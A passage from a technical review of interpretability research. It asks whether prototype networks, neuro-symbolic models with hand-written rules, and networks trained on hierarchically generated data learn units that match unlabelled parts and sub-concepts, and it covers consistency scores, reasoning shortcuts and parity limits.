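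Their other experiment is closer to ordinary use. They saved the pictures of 100 randomly chosen species as heavily compressed JPEG files, left those of the other 100 species unchanged, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. When they replaced a compressed test picture with the original, the scores of its best prototypes dropped sharply, although the two pictures looked almost the same. The prototypes evidently depended partly on compression marks. This wasn't visible in the explanation, because the highlighted patch still showed a recognisable part of a bird. Training on altered pictures made the prototypes more robust but lowered accuracy.

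Both experiments rest on examples. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) instead used two scores based on the positions of 15 body parts that annotators marked in CUB. They drew a box of 72 × 72 pixels around the point where a prototype matched best and noted which parts fell inside it. A prototype is consistent if the same part is inside the box in at least 80% of the test pictures of its species, and the consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent. The stability score is the percentage of cases in which random noise leaves the set of parts in the box unchanged.

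The table shows the lowest and highest results over five base networks. ProtoTree, ProtoPool and TesNet are later relatives of ProtoPNet.

| | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10–22% | 20–29% | 69–73% |
| ProtoPNet | 15–32% | 54–60% | 78–80% |
| ProtoPool | 32–49% | 55–63% | 78–82% |
| TesNet | 47–63% | 58–68% | 81–85% |
| Huang and colleagues | 57–72% | 64–72% | 83–87% |

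At least two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes therefore did not correspond to a fixed part, even within one species. This result is especially poor because the test is lenient. The box covers about a tenth of the picture, and several of the marked parts lie close together on a bird's head, so a box near the head has many chances to pass.

Huang and colleagues noticed that, under the separation loss, a wing prototype for the chipping sparrow has to ignore the almost identical wing of the field sparrow. One of their changes was therefore to let each prototype affect only its own species' score. With ResNet-34 as the base, this raised consistency from 53% to 68%. It also raised the average number of near-duplicates that each prototype had among other species' prototypes from 3.9 to 8.5. Shared parts had thus been a source of inconsistency, but the network now learned the same wing several times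 instead of having a single unit for wings.

They also addressed the assumption that a position in the last layer corresponds to the same position in the picture. Deep layers mix information from wide areas, which can obscure where it came from. They added a loss that made the similarities between positions in the deep layer resemble those in a shallow one, and this raised consistency by a further 3 points.

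Accuracy and consistency rose together in these networks, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues found that more accurate ordinary classifiers tend to have less interpretable units. The designs may explain the difference, because a part-prototype network that compares a head with a stomach is likely to choose the wrong species, while an ordinary network can combine mixed units without losing accuracy. The comparison between designs is weak evidence for this explanation, since newer designs may improve on older ones in several ways at once. But ProtoPNet's consistency also increased during training, and it was more accurate on the species whose prototypes were more consistent.

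### Filters as prototypes

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) responds to the same problem, that one prototype can refer to several different things. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains that the network uses the channels of its last convolutional layer as prototypes, rather than separate prototype vectors. This design is close to the 2016 hypothesis, which concerns such filters.

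A softmax across the channels at each position in the picture assigns each patch mainly to one channel. Each channel then passes on its highest value, and the output layer combines these values using only a few positive weights. GSMax allowed one active unit per group for the whole picture, which suits kinds. Applying the softmax at each position suits parts, because a fin channel and a tail channel can both be active in different places in the same picture. Since no channel is assigned to a class in advance, several classes can share one.

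A loss that uses no labels helps determine what the channels respond to. The network receives two altered copies of each picture, and if z′ and z″ are the channel probabilities at matching positions, the loss is the average of −log(z′ · z″). With two channels, the loss is 0.69 if both copies give (0.5, 0.5), 0.20 if both give (0.9, 0.1), and zero only if both give the same channel a probability of 1. The loss therefore encourages the probabilities to concentrate on one channel as well as to match. Assigning every patch to the same channel would also minimise it, so another loss, with the same purpose as the diversity loss for sub-classes, encourages each channel to be the most probable one somewhere in every batch.

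Two copies of a picture can also match on features that people wouldn't single out, such as a patch of feathers with no clear boundary. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often encounter prototypes in PIP-Net's explanations that lack conceptual clarity.

### Prototypes on a class tree

ProtoTree is the only prototype network so far with a hierarchy beyond parts and classes. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) introduced it. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and learns the arrangement from class labels alone. Its prototypes don't belong to particular classes, and the absence of a part can count as evidence. But the tree's branches serve to separate the classes, and need not correspond to natural groups of birds. ProtoTree also had the lowest consistency in the table, although the score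 suits it poorly because it assumes that each prototype has a class.

HPnet, from Hase, Chen and colleagues' *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019), uses a human-defined tree that groups 15 ImageNet classes under broader ones such as animal, vehicle and weapon. Each class with subdivisions has its own layer of prototypes, eight for each subdivision. The network multiplies the probabilities along the path from the root of the tree to a class. If a picture has a 0.9 probability of showing a vehicle, and a 0.8 probability of showing an ambulance given that it shows a vehicle, the probability of an ambulance is 0.72. The ambulance prototypes only have to distinguish ambulances from pickups and sports cars, the other vehicles in the tree.

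Some of the broad prototypes matched shared parts. The five test patches closest to one vehicle prototype showed wheels of both pickups and sports cars. This fits the idea that broad labels favour parts that several kinds share. But Hase and colleagues point out that the classification losses at all the levels add up to the ordinary loss for the narrowest labels. The network therefore learned from those labels and the tree together, so the result doesn't test training on broad labels alone. Unlike most of these studies, theirs didn't use ImageNet weights trained on a larger set of classes.

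HPnet classified 82.6% of the test pictures correctly and chose the right broad class for 62.2% of pictures of kinds of object it had never seen, such as forklifts. A network without prototypes did about as well (82.2% and 62.3%). The researchers judged the prototypes by how often their nearest patches came from the right class, which was 76–79% of the time in the test pictures. A prototype could pass this test while matching a different part of the object in every picture.

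### Traits on an evolutionary tree

Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues (2024), in *What Do You See in Common?*, identified a weakness in this design. The prototypes at a node can fit the class labels without describing anything the node's classes have in common. If a node contains lions and bobcats, for example, one prototype for the lion's mane and another for the bobcat's spots would together recognise every picture there, but both prototypes belong one level further down the tree.

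HComP-Net follows the evolutionary tree of 190 bird species. It uses PIP-Net's losses and adds one to penalise prototypes that are too specific. Let G be the sum of a prototype's scores over a batch of pictures. PIP-Net's penalty for unused prototypes is −log tanh(G), which is close to zero once G is 3 or more. HComP-Net computes this penalty separately for each species below the prototype's node and sums the results. A prototype with G = 3 on lions and 0.05 on bobcats then has a penalty of 3.0, while one with G = 1.5 on each has a penalty of 0.2. Another loss discourages prototypes from matching species on neighbouring branches. If the species below a node have no common trait, a learned mask marks the node's prototypes as too specific without removing them from the classifier.

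To test the prototypes, Manogaran and colleagues used a measure from PIP-Net called part purity. For each species on a prototype's branch, they took the ten pictures on which the prototype scored highest and counted how often each of the 15 marked parts lay in a small box around the match. They kept each part's lowest frequency among the species, and the prototype's purity is the highest of these values. A purity of 0.8 means the same part was in the box in at least 8 of the 10 pictures for every species on the branch.

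| | Average part purity |
|---|---|
| HPnet | 0.14 |
| HComP-Net without the new loss or the mask | 0.68 |
| With the new loss | 0.72 |
| With the mask | 0.75 |
| With both | 0.77 |

Most of the improvement came before the loss that enforces common traits was added, and Manogaran and colleagues credit it to a method taken from PIP-Net, training on altered copies of images. HPnet is also a weak baseline, because it recognised only 36% of the birds. HComP-Net recognised 70%, still well below the 83% for PIP-Net, which has no tree. The mask raises purity partly by leaving out the worst 17% of the prototypes, whose average purity was 0.29.

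The tree did help with birds from outside the training set. When the researchers held back four species, the network placed 53–97% of the pictures on the right branch, depending on the species, against 10–49% for HPnet. Purity can show that a prototype sits on the head of every pelican, but it can't confirm that the prototype represents a trait. People looked at the pictures and interpreted the prototype as detecting a white crown.

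### The hierarchy that people supplied

The designs differ in how much of the hierarchy the network had to find for itself.

| Design | Supplied by hand | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | The number of levels and of capsules in each | What each lower capsule represents and which whole it joins |
| ProtoPNet | Ten prototypes for each class | The part that each prototype matches |
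| PIP-Net | The largest possible number of prototypes | The parts, and which classes share them |
| ProtoTree | The use of a decision tree | The prototypes and their arrangement |
| HPnet | The full class tree | Parts that distinguish the branches at each node |
| HComP-Net | The evolutionary tree | Parts common to all the species on a branch |

HPnet and HComP-Net arrange kinds of object in a tree and attach parts to its nodes. They don't compose a prototype for a head from prototypes for an eye and a beak. Both networks also need a label for every kind at the bottom of the tree. Applying them to the fish in CIFAR-100 would require labelling which fish are trout, and the 2016 hypothesis was meant to avoid that work. Only the capsule network was meant to assemble parts into larger parts using labels for the whole, but it did not form a tree of parts.

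### Evaluation since 2024

Researchers now evaluate prototypes much more often than when ProtoPNet appeared. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists the consistency and stability scores among several methods, along with tests on human participants and shared software for comparing designs. *Tell me why* (2025) applied the two scores to FunnyBirds instead of CUB. FunnyBirds is a set of artificial birds with precisely marked parts. The paper also introduced a score for how much of a prediction the displayed prototypes account for, since a network could have perfectly consistent prototypes and still base most of its decision on something it doesn't display.

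Consistency doesn't guarantee variety either. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), Zhu, Fan and colleagues observe that prototypes usually concentrate on redundant concepts. Ten prototypes that all match a sparrow's head would each pass the consistency test but together reveal only one part.

*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) extracts prototypes from a classifier after ordinary training, rather than building them into the architecture from the start. These prototypes describe what the classifier learned without a prior for parts.

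## Giving the network the rule that joins sub-concepts into labels

Capsule and prototype networks have to learn how parts combine into wholes. A stronger prior is to give the network a hand-written rule that turns sub-concepts into a label. The network then only has to learn to recognise the sub-concepts, still from labels alone. Of all assumptions about composition, this one should be the most likely to align units with concepts nobody labelled. It does so almost perfectly for some rules, but for others no amount of labelled data is enough.

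### Reading digits from their sums

The standard test uses pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, labelled only with their sum, so a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 have the label 8. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language that combines logical rules with neural networks. Its program for this task has one rule: if the first picture shows *a* and the second shows *b*, the sum is *a* + *b*. The same network reads each picture separately and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits.

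Let p(a) be the probability that the first picture shows a, and q(b) the probability that the second shows b. The program adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that fit the label s:

P(s) = Σ p(a) q(b), over all a and b with a + b = s.

For the label 3, the possible digit pairs are (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). Let p(a) and q(b) be the probabilities the network assigns to digit a in the first picture and digit b in the second, and let P(s) be the total probability of the pairs that add up to s. The loss is −log P(s), and its derivative with respect to q(b) is −p(s − b)/P(s). The probabilities the network assigns to one picture therefore determine what it learns about the other. Suppose it assigns 0.9 to 1 and 0.1 to 2 for the first picture, and 0.1 to each of the ten digits for the second. Then P(3) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10. The derivative is −9 for q(2) and −1 for q(1), so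 training favours reading the second picture as a 2 nine times as strongly as reading it as a 1.

A few labels determine both digits, since a sum of 0 can only come from two zeros and a sum of 18 only from two nines. Once the network recognises zeros, it learns to recognise ones from pairs with the sum 1, and so on.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer account, reports that the program got 97.2% of the sums right after training on 30,000 pairs. If errors on the two digits are independent, its digit reader read about 98.6% of single digits correctly. An ordinary convolutional network trained to predict the sum directly got 93.5% of the sums right. With 3,000 pairs the gap was wider, at 92.2% against 78.3%, because the ordinary network has to learn 100 combinations of digits and the digit reader only ten digits. The digit reader also worked on sums of two-digit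 numbers without further training, with 93.4% accuracy.

So the digit reader's ten outputs match ten concepts that had no labels of their own. The test is still in use, and *DeepProofLog* (2025) extends it to long numbers, with a rule for carrying digits.

### Four readings of a bit

Suppose we replace the digits with pictures of a 0 or a 1, and one shared network reads both pictures. If it reads all pictures of the same bit alike, it has only four possible readings: the correct one, the one with 0 and 1 swapped, the one that reads every picture as 0, and the one that reads every picture as 1. The table shows the labels each reading produces for the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, in that order, under the rules AND and XOR. AND gives 1 only if both bits are 1, and XOR gives 1 only if the bits differ.

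| Reading | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 as 0, 1 as 1 (correct) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 0 as 1, 1 as 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Both as 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Both as 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Under AND, every wrong reading of the bits gives at least one wrong label, so labels for all four pairs determine the bits. Under XOR, the reading that swaps 0 and 1 gives the correct label for every pair, so more pictures won't help.

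Small changes to the task can change which readings the rule permits. If the training pictures never include the pair 11, AND also permits reading everything as 0. With three bits instead of two, XOR gives 1 when the number of ones is odd. This rules out swapping 0 and 1, because flipping all three bits turns an even number of ones into an odd number, and vice versa.

The DeepProbLog researchers ran into the XOR problem in an experiment with pictures of two coins, labelled "same" or "different". They trained two networks, each meant to read one coin. The rule allows four equally good solutions, since either network can read either coin, and both can call heads "tails". Of 100 runs, 56 found no solution, 33 found one of the three unintended solutions and 11 found the intended one. When ten examples also had a label for one of the coins, 92 runs found the intended solution.

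In another test, they showed the network three pictures of digits, the third digit being the sum of the first two, and gave no number as a label. The network soon classified every picture as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. A strong enough penalty for using only a few digits overall prevented this.

### Counting the wrong solutions

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formally defines such failures as reasoning shortcuts. A reasoning shortcut assigns concepts to inputs in a way that fits the training labels as well as any other but doesn't match the true concepts. The definition excludes ordinary errors, which better training or more examples of the same kind could correct.

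To count shortcuts, they assume that each picture determines its true concepts g and that the concepts determine the label through the rule β. A reading α replaces the true concepts g with α(g). It fits the data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training.

The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that pass this test, minus one for the correct reading. This count excludes networks that mix readings. In probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, any mixture of two readings that fit the data also fits, though some designs can't express every mixture. If only the correct reading fits, no mixture is a shortcut either.

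When a network looks at all the objects together, it can read each combination of concepts as any combination with the same label. If nᵧ combinations have the label y, and all of them occur in training, the number of readings that fit the labels is the product of nᵧ^nᵧ over the labels. For XOR with two bits, each label has two combinations, which gives 2² × 2² = 16 readings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same count. For AND, three combinations have the label 0 and one has the label 1, which gives 3³ × 1 = 27. AND has more wrong readings than XOR if the network reads both bits together, but AND has none if the network reads them separately. In digit addition, the ten pairs that add up to 9 alone contribute a factor of 10¹⁰.

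### What removes them

Separate processing is the least demanding remedy. In digit addition, a pair that shows the same digit c twice has the label 2c, so a shared reader must satisfy α(c) + α(c) = 2c, and the only solution is α(c) = c. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested this with three ways of using a rule: DeepProbLog, the semantic loss (which penalises concept predictions that are inconsistent with the label) and logic tensor networks (which replace true and false with degrees of truth). For each method, they trained networks until 30 fitted the labels almost perfectly. None of these networks learned a shortcut with separate processing, whereas without it 83–100% did for digit addition and all did for three-bit XOR.

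Separate processing is not enough if the training data leave out too many combinations. In a version of digit addition called MNIST-EvenOdd, the network saw only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs. The even digits appeared in the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd digits in 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. If the network reads a 6 as t, the four even sums force it to read 0 as 6 − t, 4 as 10 − t, 8 as t + 2 and 2 as 8 − t. All of these are digits when t is between 1 and 6. The odd digits also have six solutions, so 36 readings fit the data, and only one is right. (The paper's appendix counts 49, but some of those break one of the sums.)

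Labels for one even digit and one odd digit should be enough to make the network read all ten correctly. If it must read 4 as 4, then t = 6 and every even digit is correct. A label for 9 does the same for the odd digits. The table shows F1 scores for the digits, as percentages, when the researchers tried these labels and two other remedies. Reconstruction trains the network to redraw each picture from the concepts it reads, and the entropy penalty pushes it toward using all ten digits equally often.

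| | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The scores near zero mean that the networks misread almost every digit but still got most of the sums right. The labels for 4 and 9 were sufficient in theory, but on their own they barely helped two of the three methods. Those networks can't have fitted both the sums and the digit labels, so training must have stopped at a poor solution. A count of zero shortcuts guarantees correct concepts only if the network reaches the best possible fit.

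Reconstruction rules out readings that merge different combinations, because the network couldn't redraw the pictures from the merged concepts. This reduces the number of possible readings from the product of nᵧ^nᵧ to the product of nᵧ!, or from 16 to 4 for two-bit XOR without separate processing. Reconstruction doesn't rule out the swap, since a network can redraw a 0 from the code "1". The reduction depends on the assumption that the network separates concepts from style, such as handwriting.

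Training on two tasks can succeed where training on either one alone fails. With only the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), the sums are consistent with two readings, the correct one and one that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products rule out the second reading, because it turns (1, 3) into (0, 4), and 0 × 4 isn't 3. The products alone wouldn't determine how to read 2, since it appears only with 0, and 0 times any digit is 0. DeepProbLog's F1 score for the digits was 0 after training on sums, 38 after training on products and 99.8 after training on both. The other two methods also exceeded 98 with both tasks.

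### Pedestrians and red lights

The same ambiguity occurs in photographs. BDD-OIA is a set of pictures from car cameras, labelled with what the car may do, such as stop or turn left. Part of the rule is that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still makes the right decision every time. If someone reused its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would not stop for pedestrians.

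Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on these pictures with a rule covering 21 concepts. The model reached an F1 score of 71.4 for the actions but only 39.4 for the concepts. For some actions, it gave every scene the same combination of concepts. The entropy penalty raised the concept score to 48.1, and training with concept labels raised it to 60.5, while the score for actions fell to 68.2. Concept labels thus improved the concept score much more than the unsupervised entropy penalty did, but the 2016 hypothesis was meant to avoid the need for them.

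### When the network learns the rule too

An ordinary classifier is not given a rule, so it must learn both what its units stand for and how to combine them. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to this case. Renaming concepts no longer counts as an error. If the network swaps 0 and 1 but its learned rule swaps them back, a person can find the right names afterwards. A joint reasoning shortcut is a solution that fits the labels but whose concepts or rule remain wrong after any such renaming.

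This standard is closer to the 2016 hypothesis, which also leaves the naming of units until after training. Under it, some solutions no longer count as shortcuts, but learning the rule adds many more shortcuts than this removes. In one task, the label is only whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. With digits limited to 0–4, the number of shortcuts rises from fewer than 200 with a fixed rule to about 100,000 with a learned one.

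The table compares DeepProbLog, which received the rule, with a concept bottleneck that had neither the rule nor concept labels. Both read the two digits separately. The figures are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The researchers matched the learned concepts to digits before scoring them, and scored the learned rule by applying it to the true digits.

| Task and network | Label | Digits | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
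| Sum, DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | Given |
| Sum, bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Odd or even, DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | Given |
| Odd or even, bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

When the labels were sums, the bottleneck did as well without the rule as DeepProbLog did with it. Two different digits give different sums when added to the same third digit, so a network that merged them would get labels wrong. The odd-or-even task requires distinguishing only two kinds of digit, and the networks merged many of the ten digits. The results depended more on whether predicting the label required telling the concepts apart than on whether the network was given the rule.

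Merging digits also made the learned rules fragile. In one experiment, the training pairs never had an even digit first and an odd digit second. The bottleneck's F1 score was 0.99 on the kinds of pairs in the training data and 0.01 on the missing kind. It may have learned to subtract one digit's parity from the other's, which gives the right answer for every training pair but not for the missing ones. Full concept labels raised the score on the missing pairs to only 0.40. The score reached 0.97 when the researchers also trained the rule directly on the true digits.

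Bortolotti and colleagues proved that if a task has no joint shortcuts of the countable kind, a network that fits the labels as well as possible must have the right concepts and rule, up to renaming. The proof requires that the network can't improve its fit by hedging between concepts. But the remedies that remove shortcuts in theory helped little in practice. On the odd-or-even task, neither reconstruction nor the entropy penalty improved the concepts. A contrastive loss stopped the network from merging digits but didn't improve how well the concepts matched the digits.

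### Newer tests and remedies

A shared set of tests for this problem, rsbench, includes arithmetic, logical puzzles and driving scenes. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) used it to test a prototype-based method that needs labels for only a few examples. The method learned substantially better concepts on MNIST-EvenOdd, BDD-OIA and a logical puzzle. It relies on the pictures forming clusters that correspond to concepts, which reduces the number of shortcuts.

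*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rule, such as two concepts that can be swapped without breaking any constraint, so one can check a rule for shortcuts before training. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) put the rules and constraints into a single matrix and found that how a system connects them to the network strongly affects whether it learns shortcuts.

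Another approach is to accept the ambiguity and try to make it visible. An ensemble of concept readers can spread its predictions over several interpretations that all fit the labels. Disagreement among the readers then shows which concepts the rule doesn't determine. This doesn't align any unit, but it gives users reason not to trust the units' names. The overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, revised in August 2026, still lists finding effective remedies that don't require costly annotation as an open problem.

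### The rule for fish

In CIFAR-100, the full rule for the label "fish" is that the picture shows an aquarium fish, a flatfish, a ray, a shark or a trout. A network can map each kind to any of the five without changing a label, so 5⁵ = 3,125 mappings fit the rule. Only 5! = 120 of them keep all the kinds apart, and these differ only in which unit stands for which kind. The other 3,005 merge at least two kinds. Better coverage can't prevent this because the training set already contains every kind, and separate processing can't prevent it when a picture shows a single fish.

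Li and colleagues had in effect tested this rule in 2016. Their control network took the maximum over the units in each group, which is a way of computing "or". On CIFAR-100, its units matched sub-classes no better than random units would. The matching improved when they added competition, so the rule contributed little on its own.

If the five units could respond only to the kind of fish, reconstruction would leave only the 120 readings that keep the kinds apart. But reconstruction, like other label-free losses, also rewards units for recording the background.

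A general preference for hierarchy contains less information than this rule. Five of the 3,005 merged readings treat every fish as the same kind. The other 3,000 still have units for narrower concepts feeding into a unit for a broader one, so a prior that only favours hierarchy would not rule them out. The count doesn't measure how often training would produce each reading, and pictures of trout may resemble one another enough for a network to keep them together. A prior can also restrict the units themselves, as competition does, rather than how they combine. Alignment is more likely for parts, because labels that use the same parts in different combinations constrain them much as sums and products together constrain the digits.

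## Learning from data that are themselves built as a hierarchy

The priors so far are all additions to an ordinary network. Even without them, a convolutional network has many layers of small local filters, which should suit pictures made of parts within parts. If pictures have that structure, training on labels alone might be enough to find the hidden parts. Photographs are a poor test of this because nobody knows their true hierarchy, so theorists generate artificial data from a hierarchy they choose.

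### A grammar for pictures

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates each input from its label downwards. The label expands into a tuple of s symbols, each of these expands into s lower-level symbols, and after L steps the sᴸ symbols at the bottom form the input. Every label and symbol has m possible expansions, which the researchers draw at random and then keep fixed. The generator picks one of the m at random each time it expands a label or symbol. Expansions of the same symbol are synonyms, and no tuple can be an expansion of two different symbols.

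In a small example with two levels, everything expands into a pair (s = 2) in one of two ways (m = 2). The labels are "fish" and "mammal", the hidden parts are fin, eye and tail, and the visible symbols are three strokes, a, b and c. The rules are:

- fish: fin–tail or eye–fin
- mammal: tail–eye or eye–tail
- fin: ab or ca
- eye: bb or ac
- tail: cb or ba

To draw a fish, the generator might choose fin–tail, then ab for the fin and cb for the tail, which gives abcb. Each label has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible pictures. The network receives "abcb" with the label "fish", but not the information that ab is a fin.

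### Finding synonyms by counting

The labels reveal indirectly which pairs are synonyms. The table shows how often a picture is a fish, given its first two strokes.

| First two strokes | Hidden part | Share of fish |
|---|---|---|
| ab | fin | 100% |
| ca | fin | 100% |
| bb | eye | 50% |
| ac | eye | 50% |
| cb | tail | 0% |
| ba | tail | 0% |

Synonyms have equal shares because the label affects the strokes only through the hidden part. Counting labels is therefore enough to sort the six pairs into three groups. Replacing each pair with its group turns four strokes into two symbols, and the same procedure can then repeat one level up.

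Cagnetta and colleagues showed that a simplified network can learn these groups in one step of gradient descent. Each filter starts with the same response to every tuple and has a fixed random weight a_α for each class α. The step changes its response to the tuple μ in proportion to

Σ_α a_α [N(μ, α) − N(μ)/n_c] / P,

where P is the number of training pictures, n_c is the number of classes, N(μ, α) counts the pictures of class α with μ in that position, and N(μ) counts those of all classes. Synonyms have nearly equal counts if there are enough pictures, so each filter changes its response to them by the same amount.

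There must be enough training pictures to make the counts reliable. Suppose there are 8 classes, 8 symbols at each level, m = 8 and a depth of 3, with expansions into pairs. With 4,096 training pictures, each class has 512, so each of the 64 possible bottom-level pairs appears in a given position about 8 times per class. Chance makes this count vary by about √8, or 35% of its average. The true frequencies also differ by about 35%, because 8³ = 512 routes through the rules lead from a label to the 64 pairs, or about 8 to each pair. With far fewer pictures, chance variation would hide the true differences.

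Setting the two kinds of variation equal gives the general formula n_c · mᴸ, which here is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or about 0.02% of the 16.8 million possible pictures. In experiments, this formula closely matched the number of pictures deep networks needed to bring their error below a tenth of the error from guessing. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a fixed fraction of all possible pictures. Depth didn't help networks trained in a "lazy" regime, in which their internal features barely change.

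### Layers that ignore synonyms

To test whether trained networks group synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues measured the sensitivity of layer k to exchanges at level l:

S = average ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average ‖f(x) − f(y)‖².

Here f(x) lists all the activations of layer k for the picture x. x′ is a copy of x in which random synonyms replace the tuples at level l, and y is an unrelated picture. S is 0 if replacing the tuples leaves the activations unchanged, and about 1 if it changes them as much as replacing x with y.

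In networks trained on the 8-class task, sensitivity and test error fell at about the same number of training pictures. Layers from the second onwards were insensitive to exchanges at the lowest level, those from the third onwards were also insensitive to exchanges one level up, and so on. The layers thus came to match the hidden hierarchy, although the training labels described only whole pictures.

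This result is about whole layers. If S is zero, the exchange does not change any filter's output, but a filter may still respond to several hidden parts. Rotating the layer preserves all the distances in the formula, and therefore S, whereas a rotation removed most of the single-filter detectors in AlexNet.

The gradient step shows how a layer can group synonyms without having a filter for each part. In the fish example, a filter's response to the first pair changes by (a_fish − a_mammal)/16 for a fin, by the negative of that amount for a tail, and by zero for an eye. About half the filters therefore come to respond most to fins and the other half to tails, and none responds most to eyes. A later layer can still recognise an eye because it produces a response between those for fins and tails.

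Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time can learn the model from about mᴸ examples, ignoring smaller factors. In their proof, each layer represents a tuple by the probabilities of the labels given that tuple. If the labels were "fish" and "mammal", a fin would be (1, 0), an eye (0.5, 0.5) and a tail (0, 1). The layer's units therefore correspond to the top labels rather than to the hidden parts. They consider it unreasonable to expect training to find a code with one unit per hidden symbol, and they show that the network can learn the model without one.

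Grouping by label statistics also works better for some sub-concepts than for others. Two hidden symbols with the same label statistics look like synonyms. This is rare under random rules, and the theorem assumes it doesn't happen, but it can easily happen with features that appear under only one super-class, such as a trout's spots and a shark's gill slits. Parts that occur in different sets of super-classes are easier to separate. If "fish" has five expansions, one for each kind of fish, a network that learns to ignore the differences between synonyms learns to ignore the differences between kinds.

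### Labels that no local pattern predicts

Counting works only if local patterns are correlated with the label. Suppose the rules for fish become fin–fin or tail–tail, and those for mammals become fin–tail or tail–fin. The hierarchy is intact, and the two parts together still determine the label. But each part appears in each position equally often in fish and mammals, so any given pair of strokes comes from a fish 50% of the time. This is a parity rule, like XOR, and counting can't separate fins from tails.

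Cagnetta and colleagues removed these correlations from their model and trained deep convolutional networks whose layers matched the hidden tree. Test error stayed close to chance, in some cases even when the training set contained more than 90% of all possible inputs. An architecture with the right hierarchy therefore did not help when the local patterns carried no information about the label.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, isolated the effect by training small networks to compute the parity of 5 bits hidden among 128. Training failed completely when every bit was equally likely to take either value, but the networks learned the task perfectly when one value had a probability of 60%.

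A two-bit example shows the difference. Suppose the label is 1 if the bits differ. If both bits are fair, the label is 1 half the time whatever the first bit is. If each bit is 1 with a probability of 60%, the label is 1 40% of the time when the first bit is 1 and 60% of the time when it is 0. The first bit is then weakly correlated with the label, and training can use that correlation.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also proved a theorem about labels computed by a tree of logical gates, each with two inputs. Their network has one small block of units for each gate, with the blocks connected in the same way as the gates, and is trained one layer at a time. If every gate that affects the label is correlated with it strongly enough, and the input data meet some further conditions, each block learns to compute its own gate, possibly with the two output values swapped. If a gate has no correlation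 with the label, training moves its block towards giving the same output for every input.

When it works, this method aligns each block's output with one hidden variable. But the designers have to know the whole tree and reserve a block for every gate in it. The layers of Ren and colleagues' network also follow a known tree, but no unit is reserved for a particular hidden symbol, and none comes to represent one in the proof.

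Changing the training method doesn't remove the need for correlation. These trees include parities, and no gradient-based method can learn all parities efficiently if its gradients contain even slight noise. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) proves a similar limit for deep learning with noise or limited memory when the number of bits in the parity grows with the input size. The paper suggests that image labels are easier to learn because combinations of local features explain them well.

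### Recovering the tree with other algorithms

The Random Hierarchy Model mainly describes a hierarchy of parts. Mossel (2016), in *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, had earlier studied a tree of kinds, modelled on evolution. Each node has a string of letters, like DNA. A child copies each letter from its parent with probability λ and otherwise draws it at random. A label such as "dog" applies to a whole branch.

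Mossel proved that an efficient algorithm can reconstruct the tree from the strings at its tips if they are long enough and the copying is reliable enough. Two suitably placed examples labeled "dog" then suffice to label the entire branch. Algorithms that receive only summary counts of the letters under each label can do little better than guessing in some of the same cases, such as when each node has four children, λ = 0.4 and the alphabet is large.

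The algorithm would also find the breeds within "dog" without any labels for them, because it can infer the tree by comparing the strings with one another. But a classifier trained on the label "dog" doesn't need to make those comparisons. Mossel also states that his models are not appropriate for images.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2018), in *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works*, came closer to an ordinary image classifier. They assumed that each picture starts as a small map of broad categories, such as sky and grass, and gains detail level by level. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

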